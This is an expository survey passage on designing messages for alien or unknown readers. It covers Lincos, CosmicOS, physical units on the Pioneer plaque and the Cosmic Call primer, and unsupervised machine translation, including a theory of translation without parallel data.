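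He also finds a contradiction in the lesson on perception. The sender makes a noise, Ha asks what happened, and Hb reproduces the noise. Hb then says that nobody told him about the noise, that he knew about it anyway, and that he perceived it. According to Latronico, earlier dialogues had defined knowing something as having heard it from someone, so a strictly logical reader would reject Hb's statement. A more cooperative reader would broaden the meaning of "know". But Freudenthal's article describes an earlier lesson in which one actor works out that 2+2 is 4 and another says that the first "knows", although nobody had told the first actor the answer. A reader who remembered this example would not have learned such a narrow definition.

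Latronico's broadest claim is that Lincos cannot teach new concepts and only names those the reader already has. He calls the result "a mere vocabulary". To teach "set", for example, Freudenthal wants to show something that is not a set. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets, so he can't use a number and resorts to saying that the word "and" is not a set. Only someone who already understood sets would see the point. Similarly, in the fourth chapter, the actors notice that messages take longer to travel between some pairs of them than others, and Freudenthal defines distance by the delay. A reader with no idea of space would learn only about delays.

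This is convincing for basic concepts, but not for those the sender can build from others. A reader who had never thought about prime numbers could learn what they are from a definition in terms of division. Bassi therefore thinks that Lincos could teach a lot of mathematics, and even some rules of behaviour, once the reader has understood the fundamentals.

Latronico's claim is a more serious problem for the lesson on Ben and Mal. He explains what false, uninformative, unclear and uninvited answers have in common by using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. In 1975, fifteen years after *Lincos*, Grice described the maxims that people tacitly follow in conversation, such as being truthful, clear, concise and relevant. Every example of Mal breaks one of these maxims. A being that used symbols but never held conversations would see the examples as unrelated offences. A society that builds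 radio telescopes has presumably found ways to share information, so it may have similar maxims, but an artificial mind that developed alone might not.

### Solving for an unknown symbol

Later designers kept Freudenthal's method of teaching but changed what the lesson leads to. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, proposes using a short mathematical lesson to teach a programming language. He would introduce each symbol by what he calls a "solve for x" pattern, in which the reader already knows every sign except one. His example has eight lines. The table compares two guesses about the unknown sign:

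| Line received | Result if "?" means add | Result if "?" means multiply, then add one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 ? 2 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 ? 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 ? 2 = 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 ? 3 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 ? 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 ? 0 = 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 ? 4 = 4 | 4 | 1 |

The first line excludes ordinary multiplication, which would give 1. "Multiply, then add one" fits the first three lines but fails on the fourth. All eight lines fit "add, but never go above 4" as well as ordinary addition, because no result is greater than 4. McConnell says that one can see right away that the sign means addition, and a human reader would surely agree, but it takes a line such as 3 ? 3 = 6 to eliminate the other rule. A sender can find such gaps by looking for the simplest wrong rule that fits the examples, then add a line that breaks it.

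According to McConnell's *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2004), turning this kind of mathematical language into a programming language requires adding only branching and memory. Branching lets a program do different things depending on whether a condition holds, and memory lets it store and retrieve values. The sender can then combine the basic operations into larger ones. For instance, a program for the sine of an angle needs only basic arithmetic and branching, and once the reader has it, other programs can use it by name.

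McConnell sees several advantages in this. The sender can include a program for decompressing pictures, so only the lesson itself has to be sent uncompressed. A simulation can also replace a lot of description. He estimates that a program showing the movements of the thousand most significant objects in the solar system, with their starting positions and velocities, would take up less than 100 kilobytes. More speculatively, he imagines programs that act as proxies for the sender and answer the reader's questions immediately.

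### CosmicOS

McConnell's example of a fully worked-out system is CosmicOS, by Paul Fitzpatrick, who was then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), Fitzpatrick says he found *Lincos* in a library and loved how it used conversations about mathematics to convey fuzzy ideas. He wondered what conversations about programs could convey.

The version on the CosmicOS home page is 272,615 symbols long and uses four different symbols: the binary digits 0 and 1, 2 to open a bracket, and 3 to close it. It begins 00010, 000110, 0001110, with one more 1 each time, and 2233 follows each of these numbers. This sequence, a pair of empty brackets inside another pair, marks the end of every statement. A reader could find it by its frequency before understanding anything else. After counting, the message lists some primes and some squares. *Building CosmicOS Messages* (Fitzpatrick,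 2016) describes a version in which each number comes with a label. The reader sees one label on every number from 0 to 15 and another on 0, 1, 4 and 9, and has to work out what each label means.

The outline in CosmicOS's *Coding for contact* introduces comparisons and logic early, then continues with conditionals, pairs, lists, the numbers pi and e, sets, networks and a Turing machine, followed by the chemical elements and simulated logic gates. The home page adds a very small interpreter for Java programs and a game that runs on it. Fitzpatrick teaches the first operations by example alone. Once the reader has learned enough of them, Fitzpatrick usually gives both a definition and examples for new ones. One line might define "square" as multiplying a number by itself, and the next might state that 100 equals the square of 10.

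Fitzpatrick originally wrote words as numbers too. A technical note, CosmicOS (2014), shows how "20 equals 5 plus 15" becomes (2 20 (10 5 15)). The first number in each bracket refers to a stored operation, so the 2 means "equals" and the 10 means "plus". This keeps the language simple, but 10 can also be a quantity elsewhere in the message. Fitzpatrick considered using conspicuous numbers for operations, such as 345391 for "plus". This would make the message longer, but a reader who searched for 345391 would find only the places where the sender meant "plus". The project's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, says that converting every word into an arbitrary number "does not seem very kind to the reader" and that the project now uses other encodings.

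Every complete statement in CosmicOS should come out true when run, so readers can check their guesses. If a reader thinks 10 means "times", the inner bracket gives 75, which doesn't equal 20, so the guess must be wrong. Someone reading Lincos could check a sum this way by hand. With CosmicOS, a reader can write an interpreter and rerun the whole message after each new guess. For logic circuits, Fitzpatrick sends a program that simulates them, so the reader can also build circuits beyond the examples and see what they do.

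An interpreter that took "equals" to mean "always true" would still pass the check, because it would accept every equation in the message. To rule this out, the sender has to include false cases, such as a statement that 2 does not equal 3. McConnell recommends sets of both true and false examples.

A reader can also run a program correctly without learning what it represents. Fitzpatrick's documentation describes a small adventure game in which a character moves from room to room. The program would run the same way for a reader who thought the rooms were chemical states and the character was a molecule. McConnell warns that people who received alien programs might run them without understanding their purpose.

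Programmers have decoded a fictional message of this type. *ICFPC 2020* (2020), a contestant's account of a programming competition, describes how the organisers posted signals from an invented observatory and contestants worked on them together. The lessons listed in their shared notes, Message From Space, run from numbers to lists and drawing, and end with a program called Galaxy. In the notes' *#11. Equality and Booleans*, false cases help the contestants identify operator 448 as a test of equality, because it produces one sign for pairs such as 0 and 0 and another for pairs such as 0 and 1. This is good evidence that people can learn a programming language from examples, but much weaker evidence that aliens could, because the contestants had the same kind of training as the organisers.

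### Would another mind know arithmetic?

Lincos and CosmicOS both start from arithmetic, but some people doubt that arithmetic is universal. In a passage at Wolfram Science, Wolfram argues that an advanced intelligence might not consider prime numbers significant. Many simple systems can generate primes without any apparent intelligence, and he says very little human technology depends on them, though internet encryption is an important exception. He also thinks their popularity among human mathematicians proves little.

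Wolfram extends this doubt to mathematics in general, which people consider a good candidate for universal communication because it seems precise and only one version survives on Earth. When he advised the makers of the film *Arrival*, he found that explaining current mathematics without any assumptions meant going "below math" to simpler computational rules. He suggests cellular automata, in which each cell in a row repeatedly changes according to a fixed rule about its neighbours.

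The argument about primes is a problem for senders who use them to attract attention or to indicate the shape of a picture, but less so for Lincos. Freudenthal needs readers who can count pulses and follow a sum, but they don't have to find the subject interesting. Latronico notes that Freudenthal chose mathematics because he could show its elements directly, not because he thought it especially pure or universal. A sender who follows Wolfram's advice to go below mathematics can show an elaborate pattern and the rule behind it, but would still need to get from there to words for other things.

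A deeper doubt is whether every intelligence would have addition at all. Minsky answers it with what he calls the sparseness principle: when two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will usually be identical. He asks readers to try changing arithmetic slightly. If someone leaves out the number 4 and says that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and the changes continue until the new system is ordinary arithmetic with different names for the numbers. If 139 and 145 are instead the same number, then 6 equals zero, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Minsky goes too far in calling such a system useless for keeping track of real things, since clocks count hours in a cycle, but nobody could use it to count a large flock of sheep.

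The principle can also be used to answer Latronico's point about examples. "Add, but never go above 4" fits McConnell's eight lines, but it is more complicated than "add". Minsky argues that when two meanings fit equally well, one is probably much more complicated, so both sides will choose the simpler one. This works only if both sides find the same things simple.

Minsky makes a strong case that anything resembling arithmetic is arithmetic, but a weaker one that every mind will discover it. The second case rests largely on his search through small Turing machines. These work by writing symbols in a row, so lengthening the row, a form of counting, is one of the easiest things for them to do. In a different kind of computer, something else might appear first. This hardly matters for listeners who have built a radio receiver, since they almost certainly know arithmetic, but artificial minds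 of unknown origin might not.

He is more tentative about the rest of Lincos. He suspects that sparseness will support even Freudenthal's small models of social life, but admits that "at some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things have many possible variations. He also warns that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us, but some aliens might find it astonishing. The lesson on Ben and Mal may depend on such a misjudgement. People who learned fractions at school will immediately see what is wrong with 10/4, but another reader might think it the best of Hb's three answers, because it shows how to get *x* from the numbers in the question.

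## Tying symbols to the physical world

A reader who has finished a lesson in arithmetic can check that 3² + 4² = 5². If the sender then writes that a room measures 3 metres by 4 metres, and 5 metres from corner to corner, the reader can check the sum again but can't tell how long a metre is, because the same calculation would work in feet or miles. Nor can the reader learn from equations what "water" and "Earth" mean, and some philosophers argue that no amount of structure can settle what such symbols stand for. The mathematician Carl DeVito, in *On the Universality of Human Mathematics*, calls mathematics "a world of abstractions and idealizations" distinct from physical reality. Even a human who tested a message of this kind had trouble getting from one to the other.

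To tie symbols to the physical world, designers have used numbers that are the same in every system of units, objects that both sides can observe, and pictures. The 1999 Cosmic Call used all three.

### Constants and natural units

Nobody can learn what a furlong or a fortnight is from the speed of light in furlongs per fortnight. The programmer Mark Dominus gives this example in The Universe of Discourse's *A message to the aliens, part 6/23 (chemistry)* (2015), part of a commentary on the Cosmic Call primer. Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas, the Canadian astrophysicists who wrote the primer, avoided the problem by stating that a proton has 1836 times the mass of an electron, a ratio that is the same in any units. A physicist who recognises the number learns the symbols for proton, electron and mass from this line.

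Dominus is less confident about the next lines, which represent the proton and electron as having opposite charges and the neutron as having none. Opposites are far more common than pairs of things that differ by a factor of 1836.

A ratio can't provide a unit of length, so the sender has to refer to something in nature that is the same size everywhere. For the plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, Drake and the astronomer Carl Sagan chose hydrogen. According to The Planetary Society's *The Pioneer Plaque*, the designers expected it to be one of the first elements any civilisation would study, because it is the most abundant. The top left of the plaque shows two hydrogen atoms in different energy states. An atom that drops from the higher state to the lower one emits a radio wave, and New Space Economy (2025) gives its frequency as 1420.40575 megahertz. This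 wave supplies two units:

- *Time:* one cycle lasts 1 ÷ 1,420,405,750 of a second, or about 0.704 nanoseconds.
- *Length:* the wave travels 21.106 centimetres during one cycle, which is its wavelength.

The plaque shows the number eight in binary next to the woman. Her height is eight wavelengths, or 1.69 metres. The sender could also define human units this way, since a metre is 4.738 wavelengths and a second is 1,420,405,750 cycles.

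The plaque uses its unit of time in a map. Lines spread out from the Sun towards 14 pulsars, spinning stars that emit regular pulses. A binary number on each line gives the pulsar's period in hydrogen cycles, so a pulsar with a period of one second would have the number 1,420,405,750. According to an early account from Caltech, someone who identified the pulsars could work out the position of the Sun. Pulsars also slow down at a known rate, so the finder could calculate when the plaque was made by comparing their current periods with the ones on the plaque.

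The plaque has no separate signs for the two units, so the reader has to realise that a number beside a body is a length and a number beside a pulsar is a time. The records NASA put on the two Voyager spacecraft in 1977 do have separate signs, and they add the mass of a hydrogen atom as a unit of mass. The unit of time is still easy to misunderstand. Universe Today's *Communicating Across the Cosmos 4* describes it as the time the transition takes to occur, which a reader might take to mean the average wait before an isolated atom emits its wave, about 10 million years. On the pulsar map, that mistake would make the time between a one-second pulsar's pulses about a million times the age of the universe, so the reader would have to look for another interpretation.

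### Things both sides can observe

Once the reader knows what protons and neutrons are, the sender can name the chemical elements by counting them. In the Cosmic Call primer, carbon is six protons and six neutrons. For the metre and the second, Dutil and Dumas used the light that hydrogen gives off when its electron drops from one energy level to another. The wavelengths and frequencies below come from the transcription in Smithsonian Magazine:

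| Drop between levels | Wavelength (metres) | Frequency (hertz) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 1.87310 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.59881 × 10¹⁴ | 2.99473 × 10⁸ |
| 3 to 2 | 6.56285 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.56802 × 10¹⁴ | 2.99792 × 10⁸ |
| 2 to 1 | 1.21567 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.46607 × 10¹⁵ | 2.99793 × 10⁸ |

The middle wavelength is 5.4 times the shortest one in any units, which helps the reader recognise hydrogen. If the reader has measured the middle wavelength as two of its own units, then 6.56285 × 10⁻⁷ metres equals two units, and a metre is about three million units.

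Multiplying a wavelength by its frequency should give the speed of light. The product for the first pair is about 0.1 per cent too low, and changing 1.87310 to 1.87510 corrects it, so a careful reader could find and repair the wrong digit.

The primer also contains a more serious mistake, which Dominus describes in The Universe of Discourse's *A message to the aliens, part 7/23 (mass)* (2015). Dutil and Dumas defined 12 kilograms as the mass of 6022137 × 10¹⁹ carbon atoms, but the exponent should be 20, so their kilogram is ten times too small. A few lines later they gave the proton's mass correctly in kilograms. Dominus worries that a reader who noticed the conflict might not know which definition to trust. The page on units could settle it, because it gives Planck's constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, in units that include the kilogram. A reader who knows the constant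 and has already worked out the metre and second can use it to calculate the kilogram, and the result matches the one implied by the proton's mass.

With these units, the sender can describe particular objects. The primer gives the Sun's mass, radius and temperature, some of which astronomers at a nearby star could measure. It then describes "Earth" as a planet with a stated mass and radius that orbits 1.4957 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun every 31,556,926 seconds. Recipients can check these figures against one another. With the primer's value for the gravitational constant, the orbit's size and duration imply a solar mass of 1.988 × 10³⁰ kilograms, close to the primer's figure of 1.991 × 10³⁰.

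The message defines "water" as a compound of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that melts at 273 kelvin and boils at 373, which also defines the kelvin. These temperatures depend on the air pressure at the Earth's surface, so Dominus would have preferred the triple point, the one combination of temperature and pressure at which ice, liquid water and vapour can coexist.

DeVito and the linguist R. T. Oehrle designed a language around facts of this kind. According to David's *Talking to E.T.?*, they assumed that both societies can do arithmetic, recognise the chemical elements, have measured how matter changes between solid, liquid and gas, and can do chemical calculations. From this they could teach the gram, the calorie, the kelvin and units of pressure. Two civilisations could then tell each other the masses of their planets, the composition of their atmospheres and the energy output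 of their stars. Humans knew all the necessary science by the nineteenth century, so the language requires less scientific knowledge than the Cosmic Call, which uses electron energy levels. DeVito admits that getting from mathematics to other aspects of civilisation remains difficult.

Both sides can also observe the signal itself, so the sender can use it as an example, which is the closest a one-way message can come to pointing. Freudenthal used the signal to teach durations, and Vakoch's group extended the idea in a message sent in 2017 to a planet 12.4 light years away. In Scientific American's *New Keys to Help Extraterrestrials Unlock Our Messages*, Vakoch explains that the lesson moves from counting to right-angled triangles, then to the ratios of their sides, and then to sine waves. The sender can then describe radio waves, using the transmission's two frequencies as examples.

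### The Cosmic Call primer, page by page

Each of the primer's 23 pages is 127 by 127 pixels, with a frame around the edge. Nearly every concept has its own glyph, a symbol drawn on a grid of five pixels by seven. Dutil and Dumas made the glyphs hard to confuse even when noise damages them, and ensured that none is a rotated or mirrored copy of another. The table lists the contents in page order.

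| Pages | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Numerals and primes; the four operations; powers; variables; circles, pi and right-angled triangles |
| 6–10 | Particles and elements; mass; hydrogen's spectrum; units of force, energy and pressure; temperature |
| 11–14 | The solar system; the Earth and Moon; the day, month and year; land, sea and air |
| 15–18 | A man and a woman; human lifespan, mass and senses; the four bases of DNA; a cell |
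| 19–20 | A map of the Earth in two halves |
| 21–23 | The telescope and the message; the universe as a whole; questions for the reader |

In *Will Extraterrestrials Understand A Message We Send?*, Chorost lists some of the format's assumptions, including writing, numbered pages and reading from left to right. He thinks the primes on page 1 show the reading direction, because they are in order only if the reader starts at the top left.

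The equals sign shows how later pages build on earlier ones. On page 1 it connects five dots with the numeral 5. On page 6 it appears with the multiplication sign from page 2 in the statement that a proton has 1836 times the mass of an electron. On page 16 it is used to give the lifespan of both men and women as 70 years. By then the reader has seen the sign dozens of times and only has to work out the words around it.

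The meaning of the equals sign shifts, though. On page 6, carbon "equals" six protons and six neutrons, meaning that carbon consists of them. On page 16, the people of Earth equal men and women together, which equal 6,000,000,000. A reader who took the sign as strictly as on page 1 would conclude that people are a number. The glyph for "and" also changes meaning, from joining particles in a nucleus to combining two groups of people. Human readers hardly notice such shifts because everyday language is full of them.

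The glyph for a variable stands for an unknown number on page 4, but on page 23 the senders use it as a question mark, combining it with the glyphs for "mass" and "you" to ask about the reader's mass. In The Universe of Discourse's *A message to the aliens, part 23/23 (wat)* (2015), Dominus complains that this last page is vague and uses its glyphs inconsistently. He also found inconsistent notation in the chemistry, where a molecule of oxygen is two oxygen glyphs side by side on page 14 but 2 times oxygen on page 18. Readers can check a glyph's meaning when it reappears, but only if the sender uses it the same way each time.

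### Do pictures need conventions?

Vakoch argues that earlier messages linked form and content arbitrarily, a problem easiest to see in their pictures. Drake's test picture, for example, contained a stocky two-legged figure. In *Preparations for Discussing Constructivism with a Martian*, the semiotician Göran Sonesson reports that Vakoch and the neuroscientist Michael Arbib both objected that extraterrestrials who viewed the picture upside down would not be able to interpret it. Arbib also suggested a plausible misreading of the inverted picture.

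The Pioneer plaque relies on many conventions, and Wolfram Science calls it "surprisingly full of implicit assumptions". Its people are drawn as outlines, although real bodies don't have lines around them. The spacecraft's path is marked with an arrow, which a species that has never used arrows might not understand. The man raises his hand in greeting, but New Humanist's *How should we represent humankind to aliens?* notes that a viewer might think human arms are always in that position.

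Sonesson thinks this argument goes too far for human viewers. Children can interpret the first pictures they see at 19 months, and so can people from cultures without pictures. Someone who slowly turns an inverted picture will see the figure appear at some point without learning a rule. But he attributes this to human perception, including our readiness to accept a line as the edge of an object and a flat surface as a substitute for a solid scene. Other beings might have to learn these things as we learn a code.

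He also discusses a drawing that could be either an olive falling into a martini glass or a close-up of a girl in a bathing suit. An artist can show which is meant by adding a caption or more detail. More detail helps only if the viewer knows what olives look like, so a sender writing for strangers has more reason to use captions.

In the Cosmic Call, the page with the man and woman includes a curved row of dots tracing the path of a falling object, with the glyph for acceleration beside it. A reader who recognises the curve can tell which way is down, which answers the objection about inverted pictures. The page also gives a height of 1.8 metres next to the figures. The Pioneer plaque gives the woman's height in wavelengths and shows the people in front of the spacecraft, drawn to the same scale, so anyone who finds the spacecraft can measure it and compare. A 1977 article in Creative Computing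 suggested that a good message would probably contain both pictures and logical symbols.

Captions can also correct a bad drawing. The page on the human senses illustrates hearing with a wave that moves up and down, but sound consists of compressions that travel forwards through the air. Dominus suggests adding the glyph for pressure, which the primer has already taught.

Photographs and video avoid some of the conventions of line drawings. Universe Today proposes a film with sound that shows rain, rivers and waves, since the inhabitants of any planet with liquid water would have seen and perhaps heard them. This would help them recognise water in other pictures. Familiar physics helps less with human activities. Astronomy's *Will the messages we sent to the stars be understood?* gives the example of a Voyager photograph of a woman licking an ice cream cone, which an extraterrestrial would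 probably find hard to interpret.

### What different readers could use

Pictures are probably the most useful device for people in the deep future, and designers of waste markers rely on them. The hydrogen line is a riskier basis for units of measurement. Astronomers first detected it in 1951, so a society with the science of 1900 could drill a deep well but couldn't use the Pioneer plaque's units, which are based on that line. The sender can instead carve a line one metre long for these readers.

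Extraterrestrials with radio telescopes are much more likely to know the hydrogen line. According to NASA's volume, Drake tuned to it in 1960 for the first search for alien signals because he hoped that astronomers everywhere would think of it as a meeting place. The philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Andre Kukla doubt that aliens would understand the physical world through our concepts. Their doubt is a good reason not to depend on a diagram of an atom, but a measured frequency stays the same whatever theory explains it. Pictures are less reliable for these readers. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* points out that life below a planet's surface is less likely to develop sight.

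Even if physics works as a common language, it may be good only for discussing physics. Universe Today reports that the computer scientist Kim Binsted doubts it could ever convey something like the US president's good wishes, which the Voyager record includes in English. In *Communicating With Aliens*, McConnell (2021) raises a related difficulty about inner experience. A reader can learn from the Cosmic Call which wavelengths human eyes detect, but not what it is like to see red.

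Eye's *Inspiration* (2002) says the designers of the Pioneer plaque intended it for any life form or "mechanical intelligence". An artificial mind can analyse a picture without eyes by processing it as a grid of numbers. For a colour image, *Wide Cultural Communications in Interstellar Messages* suggests giving the wavelength at each point, which avoids relying on how human eyes mix colours. But the mind would still need to know something about bodies to recognise one from its outline.

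The same is true of constants. A mind trained on human writing would recognise 1836 from physics textbooks without having measured anything, while one that had only done computations might see just an even number. If the message reached such a mind as a computer file, the wavelength and timing of the original signal would also be lost, so Vakoch's two frequencies would be only two more numbers and Freudenthal's three-second tone would have no duration to measure.

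## Relying on a large body of text instead of a lesson

The writer of a primer has to show what each symbol refers to. Shostak's plan to transmit the contents of Google's servers would leave the reader to work that out. Machine translation now offers some evidence of how much such a reader could learn from patterns in the text. Since 2017, computers have learned to translate between human languages without a dictionary or any translated sentences.

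### Matching two clouds of words

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Cat" and "dog" both appear near "vet" and "fed", but "Tuesday" rarely does. A program can use these patterns to give each word a list of numbers, called an embedding or word vector, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. If each list had only two numbers, every word would be a point on a sheet of paper and the whole language would be a cloud of points.

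Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, recount that researchers noticed in 2013 that the clouds of different languages have similar shapes, even for English and Vietnamese. Those researchers used 5,000 known word pairs to work out how to lay one cloud over the other. Conneau and his coauthors did it with no known pairs. This invented example with three words shows why that is possible:

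| English word | Position | Italian word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | gatto | (−1, 3) |
| dog | (3, 2) | cane | (−2, 3) |
| Tuesday | (−1, 4) | martedì | (−4, −1) |

Someone who knows no Italian can measure the distances between the points. In both languages they are 1, about 4.5 and 5, so the two Italian words that are close together must mean "cat" and "dog" in some order, and the third must mean "Tuesday". The longest distance in English is between "Tuesday" and "cat", so the Italian word farthest from the one for "Tuesday" must mean "cat". Rotating the English points by a quarter turn then puts them exactly on the Italian ones.

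Real word vectors have 300 numbers and the clouds match only roughly, so the program has to search for the rotation. It trains a network, the discriminator, to tell rotated English points from Italian ones, and adjusts the rotation to make the discriminator fail. Once the clouds roughly coincide, the program picks out pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours and treats them as a dictionary. A standard formula then gives the rotation that brings those pairs as close together as possible. The program also corrects for "hubs", points near so many others that they would be chosen as the translation of far too many words.

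Conneau and colleagues developed a method for translating words without learning from known pairs. It reached 66.2 per cent accuracy on an English-Italian test with vocabularies of 200,000 words, compared with 63.7 per cent for the best method that did learn from known pairs. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the embeddings of separately trained neural networks.

### From words to sentences

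A dictionary doesn't give word order or grammar. Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, used one as a starting point. Their system first translates each sentence word by word, which produces bad French from English and bad English from French. It then improves by doing two exercises over and over:

- *Repairing damaged sentences.* The system takes a real French sentence, drops about one word in ten, moves others up to three places, and tries to restore the original. This teaches it what good French looks like.
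- *Back-translation.* The system translates a real French sentence into English, however badly, and then learns to recover the French from that English. The French side of the pair is always correct, so the system learns to produce good French from poor English.

Better translations make better practice pairs for the next round. A discriminator also pushes the system to represent English and French sentences the same way internally.

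The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The system scored 32.8 between English and French on a set of image captions, and 15.1 on a harder benchmark, where it did as well as a similar system trained on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes another system from the same autumn, which scored 14 to 15 between French and English but only 6 to 10 between German and English.

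### Where the method broke down

The clouds match less well for some languages than for others. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) lists word accuracies for the rotation method from 82.3 per cent to 44.0 per cent, depending on the languages and the direction of translation. In the case with the lowest accuracy, a method that learned from a dictionary reached 51.7 per cent.

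*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) cites two evaluations from 2020 in which unsupervised translation systems did worse than ordinary ones, even with several orders of magnitude more text. Two of the main obstacles were that the two bodies of text covered different subjects and that one of them was too small.

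Back-translation can also fail on its own, because it rewards consistency rather than correctness. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, describe two ways this happens when a language model is initially weak in one of the languages. The model may copy its input unchanged, so that "translating" there and back returns the original perfectly. Or it may produce the same output whatever the input, which leaves the reverse model nothing to learn from. Mixing in a few random sentence pairs helped, but their models still averaged only 16.6 out of 100 from English to Polish and 20.0 in the other direction. The averages were above 50 between English and French, with a different model that could already handle both languages.

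Large language models have mostly replaced these systems, and they did not learn to translate from separate texts alone. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), researchers trace their ability to incidental bilingual passages in the training data, where a sentence appears beside its translation. In effect, the training data contains many small Rosetta Stones. Back-translation is still used as a supplement. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) found that it improved translation into five languages with little text by 16 to 173 per cent, but they started from paired sentences, using 1,000 in their main tests.

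For someone planning to send a corpus, the modest results of 2017 are therefore better evidence than today's fluent translators. Even those results come from a favourable case, because English and French Wikipedia describe the same planet and humans wrote both.

### A theory of translation without examples

Goldwasser, Kalai, David Gruber and Orr Paradise asked what a reader could do when the source language describes a life unlike the reader's. All four work with Project CETI, a nonprofit that is trying to translate sperm whale communication.

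To define a correct translation, they imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the language of the whales. Her translations are the standard. The theory has three other parts:

- *The translator family.* The reader has a set of candidate translators, written Θ. Each candidate turns every source text into a text in the reader's language, and never gives two source texts the same translation. The mermaid's translator is one of the candidates, but the reader doesn't know which.
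- *The prior.* For any text *y* in the reader's own language, the prior ρ(*y*) is how plausible *y* is as a translation.
- *Maximum likelihood.* The reader runs all the source texts through a candidate, looks up the prior of each result and multiplies the numbers together. The reader then chooses the candidate with the highest product.

A candidate's error is the probability that it disagrees with the mermaid on a randomly chosen source text.

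A language model can supply the prior. Goldwasser and colleagues found that GPT-3 assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of the same sentence with "squid" in place of "cheeseburger". When the words "A sperm whale said:" came first, the squid sentence was more than 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger one.

The prior also penalises mistakes that look harmless at first. Suppose a candidate translates "reef" as "ocean basin" in one paragraph. "I just returned from the ocean basin" is as plausible as the correct sentence. But if the next paragraph correctly mentions all the sea turtles at the reef, the whole passage becomes about 10,000 times less likely than the correct one. Repeating the mistake puts the turtles in the deep ocean, which is also unlikely. A longer text gives the reader more chances to catch a wrong translator.

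### Sharks, salmon and herring

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theory with three Welsh sentences:

- bwytaodd siarc siarc
- bwytaodd eog bennog
- bwytaodd siarc eog

The reader knows no Welsh, but knows four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (small shrimp-like animals). "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in "sharks eat sharks". "Eog" is the only other animal that appears with "siarc", so it should be salmon, which leaves "bennog" as herring.

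Maximum likelihood reaches the same answer by arithmetic. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to assign three Welsh animals to four English ones. With four animals there are 16 possible sentences about who eats whom. The prior in this model gives each of the four known facts a probability of 5/32 and each of the other twelve sentences 1/32, in case the reader's knowledge is incomplete. Three of the 24 candidates come out as follows, if the eater comes before the eaten:

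| siarc | eog | bennog | Known facts among the translations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shark | salmon | herring | 3 | 0.0038 |
| salmon | herring | mysid | 2 | 0.00076 |
| shark | herring | salmon | 1 | 0.00015 |

Each unfamiliar statement makes a candidate five times less likely. Only the correct candidate turns all three sentences into known facts, even if the reader also considers the opposite word order, since only sharks eat sharks.

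The reader relies mostly on the sentence about sharks eating sharks to work out what the Welsh words mean. Without it in either language, the English facts form a chain of four animals and the Welsh sentences a chain of three. The Welsh chain fits at the top (shark, salmon, herring) or one step down (salmon, herring, mysid). If the reader doesn't know the word order, it also fits backwards in both places, which makes four equally good readings. Repeating the Welsh sentences a million times would not rule out any of them.

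### How much text helps

For a larger version of this example, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a limit on the error. They treat each language as a network in which items are points and facts are one-way links between them, and they assume that the links are random. Their model has these quantities:

- *r* is the number of items in the source language and *n* the number in the reader's language, which includes a counterpart for every source item.
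- *p* is the chance that any given item has a link to any other, and *q* = 1 − *p*. Each source item therefore has about *pr* outgoing links.
- α is the agreement between the networks, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical where they overlap).
- *m* is the number of source sentences that the reader has.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than the larger of two terms:

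*fixed term = 64 ln(6nʳ/δ) ÷ (α²pq²r²)*

*sampling term = (2 ÷ αq) × √(2 ln(6nʳ/δ) ÷ m)*

Leaving out constants, the fixed term is about log *n* ÷ (α²*pr*) and the sampling term is about (1 ÷ α) × √(*r* log *n* ÷ *m*). Only the sampling term contains *m*, so more text reduces only that term.

To put numbers in, take 100,000 source items, 200,000 items in the reader's language, *p* = 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

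| Sentences | Agreement α | Sampling term | Fixed term | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 | 69% | 39% | 69% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 7% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 billion | 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |

After the first few hundred million sentences, more text no longer improves the guarantee, because the source language in this example has only about a billion different sentences and a longer corpus mostly repeats itself. Doubling the agreement cuts the fixed term, the part of the guarantee that more text does not reduce, to a quarter. More links per item also reduce this term, so, surprisingly, a richer language needs less common ground.

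However, the limit is very loose. Each item in the example has about 10,000 links, far more than any food web has. In a small network the limit is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, though a reader may still do well, as with the Welsh fish.

### Ruling out nonsense

In a second model, Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about grammar. They assume only that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", and that neither whales nor English speakers produce them. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible source text into nonsense, and the reader can then discard that translator. Codebreakers use similar reasoning to work out how much ciphertext they need to leave only one sensible solution.

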